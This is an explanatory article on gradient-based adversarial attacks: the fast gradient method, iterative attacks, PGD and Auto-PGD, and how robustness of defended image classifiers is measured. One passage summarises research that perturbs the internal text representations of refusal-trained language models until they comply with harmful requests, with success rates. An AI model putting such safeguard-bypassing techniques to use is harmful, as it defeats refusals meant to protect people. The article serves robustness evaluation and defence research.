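# The fast gradient method for adversarial examples, and how stopping criteria change the strength of attacks on defended models

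## What is an adversarial example, and how is a model's robustness measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The input is usually an image. The model labels the original correctly but mislabels the altered copy, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered a set of photographs until AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one "ostrich".

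Random noise does far less damage than a deliberate change. In the same work, the model still classified handwritten digits correctly about half the time under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Deliberate changes less than a tenth as large made it wrong every time. Adversarial examples also affect simpler models and data other than photographs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples against simple spam filters back to 2004.

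To estimate how often adversarial examples would still fool a defended model, researchers usually attack the model and count its failures. The result therefore depends on the attack as well as the model.

### Logits, confidence, loss and gradient

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It returns one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the model's answer. A function called softmax turns the logits z₁, …, z_C of C classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

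pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

The number pᵢ is the model's confidence in class i. Suppose a model classifies pictures as cat, dog or truck, and gives one picture the logits 2, 1 and 0, respectively. Softmax converts these logits into confidences of about 67% in cat, 24% in dog and 9% in truck.

The loss measures how bad an output is, given the correct label y. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, which is near zero when the model is confident in the correct class and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is 0.41. If the cat and dog logits were swapped, it would be 1.41.

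Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's internal weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. For this the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL: a list with one entry per input value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, supplies this list cheaply too, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out. For a small change δ to the image x,

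L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(x, y)

where the dot means: multiply each pixel's change by its gradient entry and add up the products. So the gradient tells an attacker which pixels to brighten and which to darken, and a single step in that direction is already an attack, the fast gradient method.

### How small is small?

"Slightly" needs a definition, and most work on images takes one of two. The maximum norm of a change δ is the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm is the ordinary straight-line distance:

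‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change that the attack may make in the stated norm. A very common budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows the attack to raise or lower every value in the image at once, each by up to eight levels. For example, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

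A perturbation budget has to be stated with the norm used to measure it. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values in all. Shifting every value by 8/255 produces a Euclidean norm of about 1.74, more than three times the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. An attacker with that Euclidean budget could instead shift a single value by 127 of the 255 levels, which a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 forbids.

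Both figures are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted them from earlier work for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models, along with 4/255 for the larger photographs in ImageNet. They were chosen because changes of this size should not alter the correct label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that the benchmark's attacks at 8/255 alter images so much that even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all of them. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such norm perfectly matches what people see as similar.

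### What the attacker knows and wants

The norm and the budget are part of a threat model, a statement of the attacker's capabilities, knowledge and goals. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on having one because a claim of robustness without it is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If a defence is claimed to be robust up to a Euclidean norm of 1.5, an adversarial example beyond that limit may be worth knowing about, but it does not disprove the claim. They also admit that small norm-bounded changes match real threats poorly, but argue for studying them because a model that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings.

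An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients. Black-box access lets the attacker at most send inputs and read the outputs. Evaluators prefer white-box access, though it may seem unrealistically generous, because designs tend not to stay secret. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the algorithm for the same reason. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, but the converse does not hold.

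An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. An attacker can turn targeted attacks into an untargeted one by trying each wrong class in turn (nine runs on CIFAR-10) and keeping the successful example closest to the original input. In some applications, one kind of error matters much more than the other. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries more about malicious programs classified as harmless than about harmless programs classified as malicious.

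### Two ways to state the problem

The search for an adversarial example is an optimisation problem, and researchers pose it in two forms. In the first, the budget is fixed and the attack makes the loss as large as it can:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The last condition keeps every pixel within its valid range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this form central to the field in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by building it into training. The developer picks weights that keep the loss low even when an attacker makes the change that raises it most.

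In the second form the error is the requirement and the size of the change is what the attack minimises:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to arg maxᵢ zᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

"arg max" is the class with the highest logit, so the condition is met when the model no longer predicts the correct label. An attack that looks for the smallest change meeting this condition is called a minimum-norm attack. Szegedy and colleagues posed a targeted version of this problem in 2013. They could not solve it exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the target label, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest successful change.

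The two forms return different kinds of points. A minimum-norm attack stops just across the boundary between two classes, where the model is close to undecided. An attack with a fixed budget doesn't have to minimize the change, so it can continue until the model makes a confident error. If it seeks the most confident error within the budget, it is called a maximum-confidence attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a trade-off inherent in the problem, since more confidence in the wrong answer generally requires a larger change. Which point the attacker submits matters a good deal if the model can reject inputs it is uncertain about.

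An attack may also raise a model's loss a lot without causing an error. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has a probability above one half, so the prediction is right. A loss above 2.30 means that the correct class has a probability below one tenth, so some other class has a higher one and the prediction is wrong. Between those values, the prediction can be right or wrong.

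### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. A stricter and more useful measure would be the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. No attack measures this, because there are too many possible changes to test. With a budget of 8/255, each value of a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the number of possible images can be about 3,780 digits long. Random sampling doesn't help much either. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random tests of a system that fails one time in a billion have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Gradients make the search much more efficient, but they only describe the neighbourhood of the current point, so an attack that follows them can end on a minor peak of the loss while a higher one exists elsewhere.

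Finding one adversarial example proves that the model is vulnerable on that input. A search can miss examples that exist, so a failed search doesn't prove that the model is robust there. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 100 unmodified test inputs. If a first attack breaks 40 of them, meaning it finds an adversarial example for each, the measured robust accuracy is 60%. If a second attack then breaks 15 of the remaining 60, the figure drops to 45%. The model hasn't changed, but the estimate of its robustness is more accurate. The second attack can be worth running even if it is weaker than the first. On its own it might break only 30 inputs, for a robust accuracy of 70%, but 15 of those are inputs the first attack missed. A third attack could lower the 45% further, but no attack could raise it, because the 55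 adversarial examples already found still count.

A lower bound on the true value requires proof, for individual inputs, that no allowed change causes an error. If someone proved this for 20 of the 100 inputs, the true value would lie between 20% and 45%. For small networks, the two bounds can be equal. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, rewrote a classifier of handwritten digits as a system of linear constraints with yes-or-no variables and gave it to an exact solver. At a maximum-norm budget of 0.1, the solver found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. This exact computation is infeasible for large models. Croce and colleagues note that it is NP-hard (no known method solves all such problems efficiently) even for a network with a single layer.

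Exact solvers can also find adversarial examples that attacks miss. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, a 2018 paper on networks built to make such proofs easy, describes a handwritten "eight" that survived a gradient attack of 200 steps from ten random starting points, although the solver found an allowed change that made the network answer "two". Such misses were rare over a whole test set. For one of the paper's models, at a budget of 0.1, the attack caused errors on 2.11% of the digits, and the solver showed that the true rate was at most 2.23%. This small gap is reassuring only for networks of this type. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reduced the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to nearly zero with search methods that need no gradients.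 The gap between a measured figure and the truth can thus be a fraction of a percentage point or almost the entire figure, and the measured figure alone is not enough to tell which. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticise current benchmarks for the same reason in *Adversarial Frontiers*, since a high score may come from a strong defence or from a weak attack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 98 models that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% after the benchmark's standard set of four attacks. The second figure is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy. The best undefended model classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly.

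### Kinds of defence

Adversarial training produces adversarial examples while the model is learning and trains the model on them with their correct labels. NIST counts it among the few approaches that have remained effective, though it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs.

Input preprocessing transforms the image before the classifier receives it, to try to remove whatever the attacker added. A simple version rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, and more elaborate ones try to reconstruct a clean image.

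Randomised defences make a model's computation partly random, for example by adding fresh noise to each input, so the same image may get different labels on different runs. One such defence, randomised smoothing, returns the most likely label under noise and has provable robustness guarantees for perturbations measured in the Euclidean norm. Other randomised defences may do little more than make the attacker's gradients unreliable.

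Detection with refusal lets a model decline to answer when an input looks suspicious, for instance when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. An attack then succeeds only if the model accepts the input and gets it wrong. NIST cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as classifying them correctly.

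## How does the fast gradient method work?

The fast gradient method is the simplest gradient-based attack for testing these defences. It computes the gradient of the loss once, at the unaltered image, and takes a single step in the direction that should raise the loss most for a change of the allowed size.

### Deriving the step

Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y). The method takes the fixed-budget form of the attacker's problem and swaps the loss for its linear approximation, L(x, y) + δ · g. The term L(x, y) does not depend on δ, which leaves a much easier problem:

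maximise δ · g over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Under the maximum norm, each entry δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the other entries do. The attacker can therefore maximise each product δᵢgᵢ separately, by adding ε where the gradient entry is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient g into +1, −1 or 0. Under the linear approximation, adding ε sign(g) to the input raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|).

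Under the Euclidean norm the pixels share one budget, so a larger change to one leaves less for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, δ · g is at most ‖δ‖₂‖g‖₂, and it reaches that value only when δ points the same way as g. The best step is therefore the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε:

x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓL(x, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂

This time the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂.

Suppose an image has only three pixels and the gradient is (4, −3, 0.1). With a maximum-norm budget of 0.1, the step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The third pixel moves as far as the first, although it has a fortieth of the influence, because the maximum norm limits each pixel separately. With a Euclidean budget of 0.1, the step is about (0.080, −0.060, 0.002), which barely moves the third pixel.

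Both results are cases of a general rule. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the worst change to a linear score w · x within a budget ε is ε times the "dual norm" of w. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the dual of the Euclidean norm is the Euclidean norm itself.

Pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. Implementations usually clip the result to this range, so a pixel that is already white can't get brighter. If the gradient is exactly zero everywhere, the method has no direction to step in and returns the original image. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) lists this as one of two ways the attack can fail.

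### Names and the targeted form

Papers use different names for these steps. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the maximum-norm version as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses "fast gradient method" (FGM) for the whole family and treats FGSM as its maximum-norm member. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses FGM for the Euclidean version.

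The term "fast gradient value" comes from *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016). The method adds a multiple of the raw gradient to the image, without taking signs or rescaling to a set length. The step points the same way as the Euclidean step, but if the multiple is the same for every image, the step's length varies with the length of the gradient. In the paper's examples, the signed step altered almost the entire image, including the background, while the raw gradient step concentrated on fewer pixels and did less damage to the visible structure.

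Even in a reference text, a method's name can differ from its formula. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used collection of attack code. Its formula under the heading "Fast Gradient Sign Method" uses the raw gradient instead of its sign. Comparing published results therefore requires checking the formula and the norm as well as the name.

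To produce one particular wrong label t, the attacker steps down the loss for t instead of up the loss for the correct label:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

Some authors instead step along the gradient of the target class's logit. The two methods can give different results, because a step that raises the target's logit may raise another class's logit even more. The cross-entropy loss takes all the logits into account.

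### A linear example

Suppose a model has 1,000 input features and two classes. It computes one logit, w · x + b, and predicts class A if the logit is positive and class B if it is negative. Every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. For one input of class A, the logit is 2.5, which corresponds to a confidence of about 92%.

The attacker subtracts e from every feature with a positive weight and adds e to every feature with a negative weight. Each change lowers the logit by 0.05e, and together they lower it by 50e.

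| Size of change to each feature | Logit after a signed step | Confidence in the correct class | Typical shift from random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 92% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 82% | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 50% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | −2.5 | 8% | 0.16 |

The label flips just above e = 0.05. At e = 0.1, the model is as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one.

The last column shows the result if the attacker picks each sign by tossing a coin. At size 0.1, each feature moves the logit up or down by 0.005, and most of these shifts cancel. The standard deviation of the total is 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16. Flipping the label would take a shift of almost 16 standard deviations, which practically never happens. This is why the models in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments could tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under much smaller deliberate changes.

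In this example, the logit is linear and the loss always rises as the logit falls, so no change within the budget raises the loss more than the fast gradient sign method's step. A deep network is generally not linear, so the same step may not be the one that raises the loss most.

### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the guess on several undefended models, mostly using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The softmax classifier in the table below is a single linear layer followed by softmax. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit returns the largest of several linear functions.

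| Model | Test images | ε | Error rate after the attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3 versus 7 | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Logistic regression is the two-class linear model from the worked example, so the attack is exact here too. The model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered threes and sevens.

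A budget of 0.25 is about eight times the 8/255 that later became common for colour photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that 0.25 was reasonable because MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits easily. Their budget of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 isn't directly comparable with 8/255 because they rescaled the images first. They also changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier of the time, with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

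Combining models helped very little. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group and 87.9% when it targeted only one member. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples. This fits the arithmetic above, because random changes hardly ever resemble the worst one.

### Are networks vulnerable because they are too linear?

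One step, calculated from the slope at a single point, works surprisingly well on a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to deep networks being close to linear. Designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train, and a linear function of many inputs is easy to attack. If the function has n weights with an average size of m, a signed step of size ε moves the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any single input stays at ε. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, and they connected this with how nonlinear deep networks are.

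"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives evidence besides the error rates that models are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. When ε was varied for one digit, the ten logits followed nearly straight segments and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. When the maxout network and the linear softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The paper also tested an RBF network, which is far from linear because it gives a confident answer only near a stored pattern. The attack raised its error rate to 55.4%, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%.

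Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the argument about dimensions because adding inputs can increase the clean logit as well as the attack's effect. In the worked example, doubling the features to 2,000 doubles the effect of a signed step, from 50e to 100e. If the clean logit also doubles, from 2.5 to 5, the label still flips at e = 0.05, so the extra features don't make the attack any easier.

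They checked this by enlarging MNIST threes and sevens from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. A linear classifier had the same 2.7% error rate at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the digits required a Euclidean change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

So the argument depends on how the clean score grows with the number of inputs. The clean score keeps pace when a picture is enlarged, because enlarging mostly repeats information, but not in a network with random weights, where the contributions to the score largely cancel. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) analysed the random case in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. For inputs of Euclidean length √d, where d is the number of input values, the network's output and the length of its gradient are both around 1 with high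 probability. They proved that the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of modest constant length is therefore enough to flip the sign of the output, and for large d this step is a tiny fraction of the input's length.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, extended the result to networks of any width and to networks with more layers. They also used a weaker assumption, that the network is nearly linear along the direction of the gradient rather than everywhere around the input. Both papers support the linear explanation, but they cover only networks with random weights, like those before training, and not the trained networks that people attack.

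Linearity alone also does not make a model vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of images in which the left half was random noise and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight every pixel on the right about equally. An attacker using a signed step has to push the whole right half past mid-grey to change the predicted class, and by then a person would agree with the new label. The classifier therefore had no adversarial examples, even though the images had 10,000 pixels.

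Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found something similar in small linear networks. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget they tried. When they made the layer narrower, several classes had to share dimensions, which is called superposition. Changing the evidence for one class then also affected the scores of others, and attacks succeeded and followed the direction predicted from this overlap. They conclude that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, while the overlap between features determines which directions are sensitive. They also found the predicted pattern in image classifiers, but they claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

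*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) reports the most direct test on trained networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they are exactly linear within each of a great many small regions and bend at the borders between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every bend along a straight line between two images. They ran it on lines from a test image to an FGSM copy that the network misclassified, and on lines of the same length in random directions.

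The lines between the original images and their copies crossed many linear regions rather than staying within one. In one comparison on normally trained networks, the attack direction had a median of 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of distance as a random direction, with the middle half of the ratios between 0.99 and 1.76. Many pieces could still have almost the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line. The average error was above 250%, whereas it would be close to zero for a nearly linear network. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if too much linearity caused the vulnerability.

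This is strong evidence against the explanation as Goodfellow and colleagues first put it. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose lines on which the attack had succeeded, so their result is not evidence that the attack fails. The attack can succeed even where the original explanation does not hold, because the actual change in the loss is the average of δ · ∇ₓL along the line, which depends only on the part of the gradient that points along the step. The rest of the gradient can change completely on the way without affecting the result. Even the part along the step can move far from its starting value, as long as the loss rises enough to change the model's answer.

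The method doesn't depend on the linear explanation being correct. If the model mislabels the altered image, that image is an adversarial example, even if the approximation used to find it was poor.

Researchers have not agreed on a replacement explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is at least one cause and may be the main one, but concedes that no explanation is widely accepted. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still calls the origins of adversarial examples an open area of research.

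### Cost and current uses

The attack takes one forward pass to compute the network's output and the loss, and one backward pass (backpropagation) to compute the gradient. Checking the result takes another forward pass. An attack that repeats the step 100 times needs about 100 times as much computation.

The fast gradient method is a weak attack by current standards, but it is still highly effective against models not trained to be robust, as *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* notes. This makes it useful as a quick first check.

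Recent work mostly uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alongside other attacks. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses it as the main gradient-based test in a security score with several other components. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applies it to cybersecurity classifiers, together with a ten-step attack and three attacks that need no access to gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) presents FGSM as a foundation for adversarial testing but relies mainly on multi-step attacks because they are stronger. The small amount of computation FGSM needs also matters in adversarial training, where *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) found carefully designed one-step methods competitive with a multi-step one.

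### Predicting the gradient

For large models, even one backward pass per input can be the largest part of the computation. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the backward pass by predicting the gradient from hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next during a forward pass. The method fits a linear regression to the hidden states and true gradients recorded for a set of sample inputs. To attack a new input, it runs the network only as far as the layer it needs, predicts the gradient and steps along its sign.

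They tested predicted gradients on language models that refuse harmful requests. The attack altered the numbers that represent the text inside the model, and it succeeded if the model then complied with a request it had previously refused. On Qwen3-4B, ordinary FGSM produced 5.1 altered inputs a second and succeeded on 12.6% of the requests, or 0.65 successes a second. With predicted gradients, the success rate fell to 6.8%, but the attack produced 60.5 altered inputs a second, which raised the number of successes to 4.11 a second.

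The predictions don't have to be very accurate. In a test on another model, between 59% and 65% of the predicted signs matched the true ones. If an attacker on the linear model above got 600 signs right and 400 wrong, a step size of 0.1 would still lower the logit by 1.0. That is a fifth of the drop from using all the correct signs, but about six times the typical shift from random signs.

In the same test, fitting the regression took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the attacker had to process between 1,280 and 2,113 inputs before the method saved any time overall. A new model, goal or kind of request may require a new regression. Results also varied between benchmarks. On a second set of 50 requests, ordinary FGSM succeeded on 6% for two of the three models, and the predicted version succeeded on none. An attacker who can only type text into a model can't use these attacks directly, because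 they change the model's internal representation of the text.

This speed helps someone who needs many adversarial examples, such as for training data. It is less useful for measuring robustness, where the attack that breaks the most inputs gives the most accurate estimate. Qwen3-4B withstood attacks using predicted gradients on 93.2% of the requests and attacks using true gradients on 87.4%. When Ciosek and colleagues repeated the step ten times with true gradients, the figure fell to 64.4%, but the attack processed only one input every two seconds.

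## What do repeated gradient steps add?

An iterative attack takes several smaller fast gradient steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, so it can change direction when the loss stops rising. This helps where the loss curves, because the gradient at the original image can then poorly predict how the loss changes farther away in the allowed region.

### A one-pixel example

Suppose a model has two classes and a single input value, which the attacker may raise or lower by up to 8 levels. The loss follows straight lines between these points:

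| Change to the input | −8 | −2 | 0 | +3.5 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.925 | 0.25 |

With two classes, the model is wrong when the loss is above 0.69. At 0 the loss rises to the right, so the fast gradient sign method adds 8. This step passes the peak and ends at a loss of 0.25, where the model assigns the correct class a higher probability than it did at the start.

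An attack that moves one level at a time causes an error after two steps, at a loss of 0.70, and reaches a loss of 0.85 after three. The fourth step passes the peak and lands at +4, where the loss is also 0.85 and the slope points back, so the attack then alternates between +3 and +4. A half-level step from +3 would reach the peak.

Small steps from 0 never reach the highest loss, at −8, because the loss first falls in that direction. An attack that starts between −8 and −2 does reach it, because the loss rises all the way from there to −8.

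### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the signed step and called the result the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The iterate xₜ is the perturbed input after step t. The step size α is smaller than the budget ε. The clip function moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit and keeps every pixel within the valid range.

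Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to one level out of 255 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 10 steps for a budget ε of 8 levels and 20 steps for a budget of 16, enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the allowed region.

They compared the two attacks on Inception v3, an undefended classifier of ImageNet photographs. A single step halved its accuracy even at a budget of 2 levels. Larger budgets made little further difference until about 32 levels, as one would expect if a single step often overshoots. Beyond that, accuracy fell towards zero because the changes made the pictures unrecognisable even to people. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than a single step did at every budget below 48 levels.

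"Adversarial examples in the physical world" also introduced a targeted version of the iterative attack. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the model confuse one breed of sled dog with another. In the iterative least-likely class method, each step lowers the loss for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability on the original image, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

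### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues used the same repeated step but started from a random point in the allowed region:

x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn evenly from [−ε, ε]

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

This is projected gradient descent (PGD). It is called descent because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. The projection Π returns the nearest point in the allowed region. Under the maximum norm, this is the same clipping that the basic iterative method uses. Under the Euclidean norm, the attack follows the rescaled gradient instead of its sign, and the projection shortens any change longer than ε to length ε.

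The random start lets the attacker run the attack several times and keep the best result. In the one-pixel example, a random start has a 37.5% chance of falling between −8 and −2, where the attack leads to the highest loss. With ten independent starts, the chance that at least one falls in that range is about 99%.

To explore the loss of real networks, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. They acknowledged that their data can't rule out isolated higher peaks, and a later attack did find higher losses on their own models.

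### Momentum

The gradient can change sharply from one iterate to the next. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, therefore made each step depend on a running total of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Dividing by it keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over, and if μ is zero the method reduces to plain iteration. With T steps of size α = ε/T, no pixel can change by more than ε, so this version needs no projection to stay within the budget.

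Suppose one pixel's scaled gradient entries over four steps are 3, −1, 3 and −1. Plain iteration moves the pixel up, down, up and down, which returns it to where it began. Momentum with μ = 1 uses the running totals 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the pixel moves up every time. Momentum can also carry an attack past a minor peak where plain iteration would stay.

### Auto-PGD

PGD requires the attacker to choose a step size, and a bad choice weakens the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed Auto-PGD to set the step size automatically, leaving the user to choose only the number of steps. They had found that the loss under a fixed step size usually levels off after a few iterations, so further steps add computation but make the attack little stronger.

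Under the maximum norm, each iteration first takes an ordinary PGD step of size η to a provisional point z. It then mixes that step with the previous movement:

z = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the allowed region. In the one-pixel example, steps this large without momentum would go from 0 to +8 and then across to −8, where the loss is highest. Large early steps let the attack explore the region, and the momentum term keeps them from being too erratic.

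At set checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve η. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the first phase is the longest. The algorithm halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

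After halving the step size, the algorithm resumes the search from the point with the highest loss so far, since smaller steps are most useful near the best candidate. At the end, it returns the highest-loss point it has found.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on robust models, including those of Mądry and colleagues. They gave the fixed-step attack momentum, 1,000 iterations and a choice of seven step sizes. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss in every case, while the fixed-step runs tended to level off too early, at lower losses. Similar final losses across many runs are therefore weak evidence that the attack is near the maximum, because all the runs have the same limitations.

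The effect on robust accuracy was smaller. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 defended models. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the most consistently successful fixed-step version, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. Auto-PGD lost mainly on models with misleading gradients, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. So a well-tuned PGD attack is nearly as strong on average, but Auto-PGD doesn't need the tuning.

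### One step and several steps on the same models

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compares one-step and two-step attacks on the same ImageNet models, some undefended and others trained on one-step adversarial examples. All the attacks aimed for the least likely class with a budget of 16/256. One attack used half its budget on a random step before its only gradient step. The table gives the share of images each model misclassified.

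| Model | Unaltered images | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on one-step examples | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on one-step examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

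The trained Inception v3 makes barely more errors under a one-step gradient attack than on unaltered images. A second gradient step more than doubles its error rate.

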